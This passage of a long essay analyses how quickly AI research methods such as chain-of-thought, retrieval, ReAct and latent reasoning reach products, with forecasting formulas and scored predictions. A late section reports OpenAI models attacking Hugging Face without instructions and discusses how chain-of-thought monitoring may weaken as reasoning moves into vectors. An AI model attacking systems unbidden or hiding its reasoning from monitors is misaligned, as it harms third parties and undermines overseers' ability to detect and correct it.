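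A better design starts with every paper that meets a rule about its content, as Pan's did, and then samples at random within groups. For example, a study could check 100 highly cited papers and 100 others, then weight each group by its share of all papers. If 5% of all papers are highly cited and companies adopt 40% of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. Adoption caused some of the citations, but this doesn't bias the overall rate because the weights correct for oversampling highly cited papers.

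The study also needs a measure of adoption other than citations. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which examines safety tests for language models, mainly measures adoption by citation density. In a sample chosen by citations, that would come close to counting the same thing twice. Code is a better measure for prompting methods. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) labels prompts from public code with the techniques they do and don't use. This would still miss private code and any technique that a company had trained into its model.

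## Why some ideas are adopted faster than others

The lags for chain-of-thought, retrieval and ReAct range from 10 to 54 months, depending on the method and the end point. Each lag in the table starts from the preprint that named the method. The chain-of-thought row covers reasoning that models learned in training, and the retrieval row covers any system that adds fetched text to the prompt.

| Method | First product | Developer feature | Default | Common use |
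|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 31 | 36 | 42 | About 46, by share of tokens on OpenRouter |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 30 | 10 | 54 | Unknown |
| ReAct | 30 | 19 | 34 or more | Unknown |

All three ideas seem to have taken about two and a half years to reach a first product, but the three figures measure different things, so they don't give forecasters a general rule. The 31 months for chain-of-thought run from a paper on prompting to a product built on training. The 30 months for retrieval end with Perplexity, the first clear case, although there may have been an earlier one. The 30 months for ReAct end with o3, which learned the whole loop in training, but other products probably ran the loop with ordinary prompts before then.

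The lags for chain-of-thought and tool use also depend on each other. OpenAI trained o3 in much the same way as o1, with tools added, and released it seven months after o1-preview. The ReAct preprint had come out about eight months after the chain-of-thought preprint, so the two lags were bound to be similar.

Other end points would give a different rule. ChatGPT may have written out steps for arithmetic by default after 10 months, OpenAI offered retrieval to developers after 10 months, and it released function calling 8 months after ReAct. From these three lags, a reader could conclude that adoption takes about nine months.

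With different start and end dates, the histories of the three methods contain 7 lags for chain-of-thought, 4 for retrieval and 12 for tool use. That makes 7 × 4 × 12 = 336 ways to take one from each. If the lags were random numbers between 0 and 60 months, the chance that any given three would fall within two months of each other would be

3(2/60)² − 2(2/60)³ ≈ 0.0033

With 336 combinations, we should expect about one match by chance, so the agreement at 30 months is very weak evidence of a typical lag.

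### What might speed an idea up or slow it down

The amount of work an idea needs may explain some of the differences in adoption speed, but not all. A prompt takes almost no work, a scaffold takes some programming and a training run can take months. This fits ReAct, which Chase added to LangChain in the month of the preprint, and trained reasoning, which took 29 months to get from STaR to o1. But grouped-query attention also needs training, and Llama 2 had it after about eight weeks. A company that is about to train a new model can include a small change with little extra work, so some ideas that need training only have to wait for the next run. Basic retrieval is an exception in the other direction, since it needed only a scaffold but took 30 months to reach the first clear product.

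Companies might also adopt an idea faster when they can easily reverse the decision. OpenAI, for example, was able to close its Answers endpoint after about 20 months and point developers to a replacement. But AI21 Labs put Mamba layers into Jamba about four months after the Mamba preprint, even though nobody can simply remove those layers from the finished model. The effect of reversibility is also hard to separate from the amount of work adoption takes, because prompts and scaffolds are easy both to add and to remove.

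The quality of existing models explains more of the table. The new Bing had to wait for a better model from OpenAI, and the models behind AutoGPT made too many mistakes to finish long tasks. STaR is harder to explain this way. It worked on a model with 6 billion parameters in March 2022, when much larger ones existed, but OpenAI didn't release o1 until September 2024. Perhaps the gains became worth selling only when the starting model was better. OpenAI has published too little about its earlier attempts for outsiders to check this.

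High running costs may have held back Tree of Thoughts, which needs many more model calls than chain-of-thought, but they did not stop reasoning models, which also use far more computation per answer. Schiestle and Imbrie report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended this cost by suggesting that raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 could improve performance as much as raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. The $9 billion saved on training would cover the extra 14 cents per query for about 64 billion queries. Schiestle and Imbrie point out that a popular model may eventually use up the saving. A company can limit the expense by using reasoning only for some questions, as OpenAI did with the router in GPT-5.

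Missing infrastructure held back retrieval inside organisations, which first had to prepare their documents. It seems to have mattered less for tool use. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, the common format for connecting tools, 17 months after OpenAI released function calling, and developers evidently managed without it in the meantime.

The last possible factor is whether the company that adopts an idea also invented it. Moonshot used its own Attention Residuals in Kimi K3 four months after publishing them. But ReAct came partly from Google, while OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the clearest early developer features. Meta's researchers helped create RAG, but OpenAI was the first to sell a version to developers.

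Each of these six causes has a counterexample, and because they often occur together, three methods are too few to separate their effects. The best-supported cause is the availability of a capable enough model, so the timing of a method's adoption by companies can depend on research unrelated to that method.

### When a scaffold moves into the model

What an idea requires of its users can change after it is published. In 2022, users had to prompt a model to get chain-of-thought reasoning, but users of o1 didn't have to do anything. Schiestle and Imbrie include this kind of change among four ways in which one AI advance leads to another. A new model can inspire a better model or a new system built around it, and a new system can inspire a better system or a new model. They consider the last of these important because it lets people who can't afford to train a frontier model influence what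 the next one does.

Their oldest example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, plus a search through possible continuations. In late 2017 DeepMind combined the two networks into one for AlphaGo Zero but kept the search separate. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo had trained for several months and used 48 of Google's specialised chips; AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 72 hours with four. The improvement can't all be attributed to the merger, because AlphaGo Zero also learned without records of human games.

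Schiestle and Imbrie also suggest that rereading the question might be the next technique to move from prompts into training. Some prompts make a model read the question twice, which can improve on chain-of-thought alone. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train a model to repeat the question in its own reasoning, making the prompt unnecessary.

Retrieval has moved into models only in part. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OneGen*, tried to move the retriever in as well. In ordinary RAG, a separate model has to process the question again to turn it into a list of numbers. A follow-up such as "Who is his wife?" causes extra trouble, because the system has to rewrite it before the retriever can tell who "he" is. OneGen works like this:

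1. Before any question arrives, the model processes each document with a special token at the end. The scaffold stores the model's internal numbers at that token.
2. While answering, the model writes another special token when it needs a document. Its internal numbers at that point serve as the search query and already reflect the conversation so far.
3. The scaffold finds the stored document that best matches these numbers and adds its text to the prompt.
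4. The model continues its answer, and can search again.

Training adds a loss for retrieval to the usual loss for predicting the next token. With *q* for the query's numbers, *d*⁺ for those of a relevant document and *d*⁻ for those of an irrelevant one, the retrieval loss is in essence

*L* = − log σ( cos(*q*, *d*⁺) − cos(*q*, *d*⁻) )

Here cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the relevant document scores 0.8 and the irrelevant one 0.3, the loss is 0.47. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.97, so training raises the relevant document's score.

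Zhang and colleagues added OneGen to Self-RAG, an existing system, which raised its average score on four sets of questions by 1.5 points. They trained retrieval on about 60,000 examples, compared with a million for the separate retriever that OneGen replaced. On questions that need several documents, the average gain was 3.3 points across three models of about 7 billion parameters.

There is little evidence that anyone else has adopted OneGen. *KAG* (2024), a system for questions in professional fields, includes OneGen but introduces it as the project's own work, so KAG hardly counts as an outside adopter. If no product uses OneGen, its lag already exceeds 26 months. OneGen's design may partly explain its limited adoption. The stored numbers come from the language model, so a company that switches models has to process all its documents again. Customers of closed models also can't normally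 read the internal numbers, so only the provider could add OneGen.

Command R, a commercial model from Cohere, covers only the last step of RAG. Cohere's *Command-R* (2024) presented it in March 2024, almost four years after the RAG preprint, as a model for retrieval and tool use. According to Microsoft's *Cohere Command R*, Cohere trained it to answer from supplied text snippets and to cite the ones it used. The model also learned to choose a "directly answer" option when it needs none of its other tools. Cohere sells separate models for finding and ranking the documents.

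Schiestle and Imbrie thought models tuned for one kind of system might outcompete larger general ones. Cohere describes Command R as accurate and efficient in its launch post, but a seller's description isn't enough evidence to tell whether such models do outcompete larger ones. In its current documentation, *Command R*, Cohere recommends its newer Command A for most uses. Neither page gives customer numbers.

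These examples suggest that a model can learn some of what a scaffold does, such as when to write out steps, when to request a document and how to cite it. Information that changes, such as a company's prices, would go out of date after training, so it stays in documents outside the model.

The examples do not show how often scaffolds move into models, because Schiestle and Imbrie chose cases where this had already happened. Ideas can also move from models into scaffolds, as retrieval did when OpenAI offered it without the joint training.

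### Why older technologies look so much slower

Lags of two or three years look very short compared with the usual figures for other technologies. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, summarises a 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle, which found that software ideas such as structured programming and Unix took 11 to 23 years to mature, with an average of 17. People often say that medical research also takes 17 years to reach practice. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely.

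These figures have different start and end points:

| Subject | Start | End | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software ideas of the 1960s and 1970s | Concept takes shape | Ready for wide promotion | 17 |
| The same software ideas | Technology developed | Widely available | 7.5 |
| Academic research in seven US industries | Last finding that the product needed | First sale | 7 |
| Heart research in the UK | Publication | Clinical guideline | 13 |
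| Software in general, as Brooks estimates | Well-engineered product | Mass adoption | 20 or more |

Redwine and Riddle's 17-year period ends before an idea becomes popular. They measured popularity separately, as use by 40% and then 70% of the software community. Their lag would be longer if it were measured up to common use, as in the table of AI methods.

The well-known 17-year figure for medicine is less solid than it seems. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, found 23 papers that measured lags in health research, few of them comparable. Three estimates came to 17 years but covered different parts of the process. One added up averages from separate studies of different stages. Another covered the time from discovering a drug to selling it, but the table by Morris and colleagues lists 17 years as the top of its range and 12 as the average.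 The third, for heart research, was 13 years from publication to guideline, and 17 when the time from funding to publication was included. Only one study in the review measured the lag up to the point where doctors used the result.

The lag between research and use also varies within medicine. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a lag of 17 years might shrink to 17 months in a crisis. The first COVID-19 vaccines won emergency approval less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, although research on the mRNA technique behind some of them had begun decades earlier.

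Unix shows how much the measured adoption time depends on the choice of end point. By Brooks's account, Bell Labs began developing it in 1969 and companies were selling versions 15 years later. Linux, a free system modelled on it, began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012, 21 years after Linux began and 43 years after Unix did.

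The lag for retrieval also depends on the start date. A study that counts from when a concept takes shape might start with Microsoft's AskMSR, from 2002. The lag to Perplexity would then be about 20 years instead of 30 months. That is within Redwine and Riddle's range, so a different start date is enough to explain the whole gap for retrieval.

*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) is a fairer comparison because it measured the lag to the first commercial introduction. Mansfield asked research executives at 76 large American companies about products and processes introduced between 1975 and 1985. About 11% of the new products could not have appeared without substantial delay if there had been no recent academic research. The average lag for these innovations was about seven years. Mansfield counted only research from the previous 15 years, which rules out very long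 lags, but an earlier study without that limit found an average of 7.2 years.

Even by this measure, 30 months is much faster than seven years. Much of the gap is probably because a software company doesn't need a factory and can deliver a new method through a product that people already use. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT search to every logged-in user, nobody had to install anything. Mansfield also found longer lags at bigger firms, by 0.38 years for each extra billion dollars of annual sales. Perplexity, a start-up, likewise opened to the public before Microsoft's preview, but only two months before.

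Brooks's 20 years describe adoption by organisations. Brooks argues that many businesses wait to see how new software works for others, or don't want to change how they operate. That delay applies to a company that has to reorganise its documents for retrieval, and in 2025 Brehme and colleagues still described industry adoption as beginning. Brooks allows more than 50 years of large-scale deployment for a technology to reshape the economy. A method can therefore reach ChatGPT in three years and still take decades to change how most organisations work.

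### Whether the lags are getting shorter

The older evidence is mixed. AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation* summarises Mansfield's 1998 update, which found a significantly shorter lag for innovations from 1986 to 1994. Cao and colleagues, however, found that patents on human-computer interaction cited increasingly old papers.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) studied how scientists used 62 language models. A classifier identified which of more than 108,000 papers citing these models had used one as part of their method. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. It peaked after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. The time to peak was 27% shorter with each later release year.

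The size of that fall is uncertain. Data for the 2023 models cover only three calendar years, so they cannot show a peak after five years. Trišović also excluded models whose use was still rising, which removes slow cases, although there were only three. When Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, the yearly reduction was 17.9%. There is still a real decline, but including the most recent models makes it look steeper.

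A shorter time to peak also doesn't necessarily mean faster adoption. Suppose scientists take up every new model at the same steady pace and leave it when a better one appears. Use would peak after three years if better models arrived every three years, and after one year if they arrived annually, even though scientists started using them no sooner. Trišović acknowledges that the data don't identify the cause. The study is also about whole models, and a method such as chain-of-thought can outlast dozens of them.

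The problem with recent data is worse for the adoption lags of methods. Suppose all ideas eventually reach a product, with lags spread evenly between 0 and 60 months, and that this distribution never changes. In December 2026, the adopted ideas from December 2022 would have an average lag of 24 months, and those from December 2025 an average of 6. Adoption would seem to have become four times as fast in three years, only because the slower ideas from 2025 had not yet reached a product.

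Counting how many ideas from each period reached a product within a fixed window, such as 180 days, avoids this problem. Pan's count of reinforcement-learning methods allows that comparison for training frameworks, where a new method's chance of quick adoption fell.

AI systems that do research could shorten or lengthen the lag. They could write the code for a new method and run the first small experiments in hours. But they would also produce many more methods, and a company can test only a few in large training runs. Moonshot's problem with Muon, for example, appeared only in a larger trial, so quicker work on small models might not have revealed it.

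## Using past lags to forecast new methods

To forecast when a new method will reach products, the forecaster has to define the idea and the end point, as when measuring a past lag, and then choose a reference class, the set of past ideas to compare it with. The forecaster uses that class to estimate *p*, the chance that anyone ever adopts an idea of this kind, and *F*(*t*), the share of eventually adopted ideas that reach the end point within *t* years. Both estimates have to come from a sample that includes ideas that have not yet reached the end point.

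The last step is to allow for the time that has already passed. A two-year-old idea that nobody uses can no longer be a fast success, and it has become more likely that nobody will ever use it. The chance of adoption in the next *d* years is

*P*(adopted in the next *d* years | not adopted after *t*) = *p* [ *F*(*t* + *d*) − *F*(*t*) ] / [ 1 − *p* *F*(*t*) ]

Of 1,000 ideas with *p* = 0.3, *F*(2) = 0.40 and *F*(3) = 0.55, companies will eventually adopt 300, including 120 in the first two years and 45 in the third. After two years, 880 ideas are still unadopted, and each has about a 5% chance (45/880) of being adopted in the third year. If *p* were 1, companies would adopt 400 ideas in the first two years and 150 in the third, so the chance would be 25% (150/600).

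### Latent reasoning as an example

In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, a model's intermediate steps stay in internal vectors. The best-known version is Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), from a December 2024 paper by Shibo Hao and colleagues, including researchers at Meta. Coconut is now two years old, so *t* = 2.

Quanta Magazine (2025) explains the problem it addresses. An ordinary model computes an internal state, turns it into a token, and then has to turn the token back into numbers for the next pass. This takes time and may lose information. If *h* is the internal state at the end of a pass and *e* is the step that turns a token into numbers, the two designs differ like this:

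ordinary model: *h* → token → *e*(token) → next pass

Coconut: *h* → next pass

According to the paper's abstract, one of these vectors can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them without committing to one. Coconut outperformed chain-of-thought on some logic problems that need a lot of backtracking, and used fewer steps.

The 5% and 25% figures use invented values of *F*, because nobody has measured the lags for a large set of ideas like this one. Fortunately the result depends much more on *p*. Here is the chance of adoption in the third year for different inputs:

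| *p* | Slow lags: *F*(2) = 0.20, *F*(3) = 0.35 | Middle lags: 0.40, 0.55 | Fast lags: 0.70, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.023 | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.23% |

The chance of adoption next year varies by less than a factor of two within each row, but by a factor of more than 50 within each column. When *p* is 0.3, fast lags even make adoption next year less likely, because an idea still unused after two years has then probably failed. The chance that anyone ever adopts it falls from 30% to 20% with the middle lags and to 11% with the fast ones.

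Choosing *p* is therefore the hard part. The lowest value in the table is the share of new reinforcement-learning methods that reached a training framework in Pan's count. That is too low for Coconut, which was famous within months, while most of those methods attracted little attention. In the Tencent test of 19 changes to the Transformer, two held up statistically. Setting *p* to 0.3 assumes that a famous idea does much better than that. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 are also defensible and would give 1.6% and 9.4%.

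### Whether Astra already uses it

All of this assumes that nobody has adopted the idea yet, and whether that is true depends on how broadly the idea is defined. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, or looping, in which a model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers three times has an effective depth of 100 but stores the parameters of only 60.

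OpenAI came close to confirming the report. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the company's researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to Hashim, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the looping and said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". On December 5, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

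Looping is latent reasoning in a weak sense. The model does more computation in vectors before each token, but it still has to write out a long argument as text. Coconut allows many reasoning steps in a row with no text between them.

| Idea | First paper | State in December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing layers within a pass | Universal Transformer, 2018 | Reported in Astra, September 2026 | About 8 years |
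| Reusing layers to reason for longer | Recurrent-depth paper, February 2025 | Reported in Astra, September 2026 | 19 months |
| Feeding vectors back in place of words | Coconut, December 2024 | No known use in a frontier system | More than 24 months |

The Universal Transformer did badly in the 2021 comparison of Transformer changes. If the reports are right, OpenAI's Astra, one of the best models in the world, now uses a related looped design. Astra still wouldn't pass the strict test for a first product, because OpenAI hasn't documented that it uses looping.

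*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses a stricter definition, counting only reasoning that runs through more than 10,000 large operations in sequence without passing through text. Qwen3-235B, a deep open model, has 94 layers with five such operations each, or 470 per pass. If GPT-4 is about that deep, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would have roughly 1,000. That is a tenth of the threshold, so by this definition the change hasn't happened and the formula still applies.

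### What forecasters expected

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, put the chance that the best AI model would use latent reasoning by 2026 at 18% in both February and April 2025. The estimate fell to 13% in October and 3% in December.

When a question has a fixed deadline and nothing happens, the price should fall because less time remains, so this fall doesn't show that traders lost faith in latent reasoning. Traders were fairly optimistic about later dates. In April 2026, prices on a second Manifold market, which asked the same question with later deadlines, implied a 39% chance by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 and 65% by January 2029.

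To compare these prices with the formula, we have to convert them into yearly chances. If the change hadn't come by January 2027, the chance of it coming during 2027 would be (0.57 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 30%. For 2028 it would be 19%. We should expect the yearly chance to fall if there is some probability that nobody ever adopts the idea.

The 39% for the nine months to January 2027 is higher than the 25% that the formula gives for a whole year with *p* = 1. The market's rules probably explain part of the gap. They exclude work done within a single pass, which seems to rule out looping, but in November 2025 the market's creator said that models with a recurrent block would count. So Astra probably qualifies, if the creator accepts the reports and judges it to have been the best model of its time. A forecaster who read only the title could easily have been answering a different question.

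The market had only 16 traders, so a single trader could move the price a lot. By June 2026 the price had dropped to about 19%, according to the price site CoinRithm. Astra came out less than three months later.

In April 2025 Hao, the inventor of Coconut, was also doubtful and thought latent reasoning would need more time and research, as quoted in *Popular science article in Quanta Mag article on "Reasoning in Latent Space"*. OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in their existing designs and were unlikely to rebuild them soon because it would take so much work. Seventeen months later, OpenAI had apparently found a version of latent reasoning that needed less rebuilding.

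*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts the change in March 2027, 27 months after Coconut, with help from thousands of AI agents doing research. Looping arrived six months before that date, but the scenario describes something closer to Coconut, with a wide stream of vectors replacing the written scratchpad. The scenario also gives one path without a probability, so even an exactly correct date would be little evidence of how good the forecast was.

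### Arguments for and against adoption

These forecasts depend on whether latent reasoning is worth having. The main argument for it is that a vector can carry far more information than a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers holds 64,000 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. *13 Arguments* also gives the counterargument that the information discarded in choosing a token may not matter. Reducing a thought to a word could even help, since the next pass has less to process.

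A model that can use both vectors and text can compute anything a text-only model can, but that doesn't guarantee it will win in the end, because companies also have to train it. Ordinary Transformers train quickly because the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can process every position at the same time. In a Coconut-style model, each step needs the vector from the step before, so the steps have to run one after another. One trader on Manifold who had reproduced Coconut reported that it used few tokens but was "very compute inefficient" to train.

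Looping mostly avoids this problem. It repeats layers within each position in the text, so training can still process all the positions together. That may be why looping reached a frontier model first, and *p* should probably be lower for Coconut than for latent reasoning in general.

The extra computation that recurrence adds to training may matter less than it used to. *13 Arguments* estimates that companies once used about 100 times as much computing power for the initial text prediction as for later training, and that xAI used about equal amounts for the two with Grok 4. Reinforcement learning already generates text one token at a time, so recurrence adds less computation there. However, nearly all training data is in ordinary language, and no comparable collection of vectors exists. Another reason for doubt is that no previous attempt had worked at scale when the post appeared, despite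 some 30 years of research on making recurrent networks stable.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the text. Customers can read it to find out why a prompt went wrong, and developers can search it for misuse.

Safety researchers also want to keep the text so they can monitor it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, but they ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If looping becomes normal, other companies may add more of it until nobody can follow the reasoning.

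Not everyone blames looping. In an essay translated in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka argues that better models need to write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to get similar results, and nobody takes that as evidence of hidden reasoning in Sol. According to Astra's safety report, the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping caused this.

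Written reasoning can also become less useful to monitors without any change of method. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, and if the trend continues it will reach about 25 minutes in 2030. The 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, at 167 to 691 days, but even the slowest rate in that range gives almost ten minutes by 2030.

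The date when latent reasoning is adopted is not enough to predict how long chain-of-thought monitoring will keep working, because models may become harder to monitor for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their reasoning out, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In an earlier post, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki called this monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Pachocki said that the reasons did not depend on changes of architecture, but left explaining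 them for later.

### Scott Alexander's argument from Lindy's law

A forecaster can also ask when *some* major new method will arrive, without naming it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander addresses people who think that language models can never lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Many of them conclude that AGI must be far away, because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander's reply can be set out as four premises:

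1. The missing paradigm is about as big an advance as the Transformer (2017) or modern deep learning (2010).
2. By Lindy's law, the time until the next such advance is likely to be about as long as the time since the last one. That gives a median of nine years for a Transformer-sized advance and 16 for one the size of deep learning, with a 25% chance within about three and five years.
3. The easy discoveries may be gone, but the number of researchers has grown enough to make up for it.
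4. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mainly because companies had to scale it up. They now have the computing power, so a new paradigm would be ready much sooner.

He concludes that even these sceptics should put the chance of a suitable paradigm within three to five years at 25%.

The numbers in the second premise follow from a simple assumption. Suppose we are looking at a random moment in the gap between two advances, and *a* years have passed. Then the chance that the gap lasts at least another *s* years is

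*P*(at least *s* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *s*)

With *a* = 9 and *s* = 3, *a*/(*a* + *s*) is 9/12, or 75%, so the probability of an advance within three years is 25%. For deep learning, 16/(16 + 5.3) also gives 75%.

The weakness is the choice of *a*, which comes from the first premise. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. Counting from there gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within eight months, whereas counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s gives the same chance over more than 20 years. Lindy's law doesn't help decide how big the missing piece is, which is what Alexander and the sceptics disagree about. It is a reasonable starting point for somebody with no other information, but it rests on a single unfinished gap.

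The formula also in effect sets *p* = 1, meaning that a new paradigm is certain to arrive eventually. That is much easier to defend for some big advance than for one preprint. If ten promising ideas each had an independent 5% chance of adoption next year, the chance that at least one would be adopted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance of a new paradigm is much lower, because very few adopted ideas turn out to be as important as the Transformer.

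The third premise is plausible but hard to check. More researchers produce more papers, but in Pan's data a fivefold increase in new methods per quarter didn't lead to more of them reaching a framework within 180 days. Most of those methods were small improvements, so they may be a poor guide to rare large ones.

The fourth premise matters most for adoption. Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the time from one discovery to the next, and adoption comes later. If it takes two years to turn a discovery into a leading system, only discoveries made in the first year could be in use by the end of the third, and the 25% estimate drops to 1/10, or 10%. With a one-year lag, the estimate is 2/11, or 18%.

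Alexander is right that existing computing power can shorten the lag. AI21 Labs had Mamba layers in a 398-billion-parameter model about nine months after the Mamba preprint. But some problems only appear at scale, as Moonshot discovered with Muon, and a design that can't use today's chips efficiently would benefit less from their large supply. The five years to ChatGPT also included more than scaling, since OpenAI had to train the model on human feedback, which Alexander lists as a separate landmark from 2022.

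One point in Alexander's favour is that the important paper may already exist, since nobody could be sure in 2017 that the Transformer would take over. In that case, only adoption would remain. Alexander expects companies to leave such proposals alone while language models keep improving, then try them quickly if progress stops. Judging by Astra, companies don't always wait, at least when they can add a new idea to their existing design.

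### A forecast of six months

One forecast of a new paradigm was precise enough to score. At the end of July 2025, *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave about a 75% chance that a new kind of model would appear before February 1, 2026. The model would learn continuously from experience, somewhat as people do, or continue one of several related lines of research. It would match GPT-4 in language with at most a tenth of the parameters, and it would not be an adaptation of an existing Transformer or a model trained to copy a larger one.

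The most promising candidate was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the company Sapient. It has one recurrent part that plans and another that carries out the steps. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which many much larger models did poorly. The forecaster reasoned that the model would still be a new paradigm even if most of this efficiency disappeared at scale.

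No publicly known model appears to have met all the conditions by the deadline. Readers had pointed out at the time that the model hadn't shown any ability with language. One commenter compared it to a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, that has learned only Go and has perhaps 23 million parameters and no other skills. Another thought the researchers probably wouldn't have published if they had seen a way to reach GPT-4's level in six months. Traders in a market on the forecast put the chance at 12% and later 9%.

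A base rate would have helped with this forecast. Mamba took nine months to reach a large model, even though it already worked on language when its preprint came out. The forecast also depended on several conditions all holding. For four independent, equally likely conditions to have a 75% chance of all holding, each needs a probability of about 93%.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (*probability* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

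| Forecast | Made | Probability | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model uses latent reasoning by January 2026 | Feb 2025 | 18% | No | 0.03 |
| The same by January 2027 | Apr 2026 | 39% | Yes, if Astra counts | 0.37 |
| The same by January 2027 | Jun 2026 | 19% | Yes, if Astra counts | 0.66 |
| Small GPT-4-level model of a new kind by February 2026 (the post) | Jul 2025 | 75% | Apparently no | 0.56 |
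| The same (traders) | Soon after | 9% | Apparently no | 0.01 |

If Astra doesn't count and no other model qualifies before January, the April and June prices would score 0.15 and 0.04 instead. Traders also gave a 91% chance that the best language models in 2026 would still be Transformers, and they were. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* gave a 29% chance that the open models best at reasoning that year would have moved away from readable steps. That probably didn't happen, since frontier models were still writing out their reasoning in English in September 2026.

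These scored predictions are too few to show who forecasts methods well. They do suggest that predicting a new method won't reach frontier systems in a given year usually scores well, because most don't, but it scores badly in the year when one does. Most other predictions can't be scored. For example, OpenAI expected open standards for connecting tools to emerge, and they did 20 months later, but it had given no date or probability.

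### When inside evidence should override the base rate

A base rate is suitable when a forecaster knows nothing special about the case, but OpenAI's staff knew a great deal about reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of these models. STaR was then about 15 months old, and o1-preview was more than a year away. Anyone who had seen those results should not have relied on the average lag of earlier papers.

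How far evidence should move a forecast depends on how much more likely it would be if adoption were coming than if it weren't:

odds after = odds before × *P*(evidence | adoption coming) / *P*(evidence | not coming)

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If evidence is 20 times as likely when adoption is coming as when it isn't, the odds become roughly even. If it is only twice as likely, the chance rises to just under 10%.

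An engineer's enthusiasm for a method is usually weak evidence that it will be deployed, because researchers often speak well of ideas that their companies never release. In 2025 a trader on Manifold bet on latent reasoning and cited a podcast in which Jack Rae, a technical lead for Google's Gemini 2.5, had spoken well of it. The market probability had fallen to 3% by December. Evidence about a particular model that is close to release deserves much more weight. It can still be wrong, but a company would normally deny a false report about its main product, and OpenAI's researchers instead explained how they had limited the looping.

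The evidence also has to be about the event being forecast. The news about Astra should have raised a forecast for looping from 5% to well above 50%. It should have moved a forecast for Coconut much less, because a company that can get some of the benefit from looping has less reason to build Coconut, the harder version.
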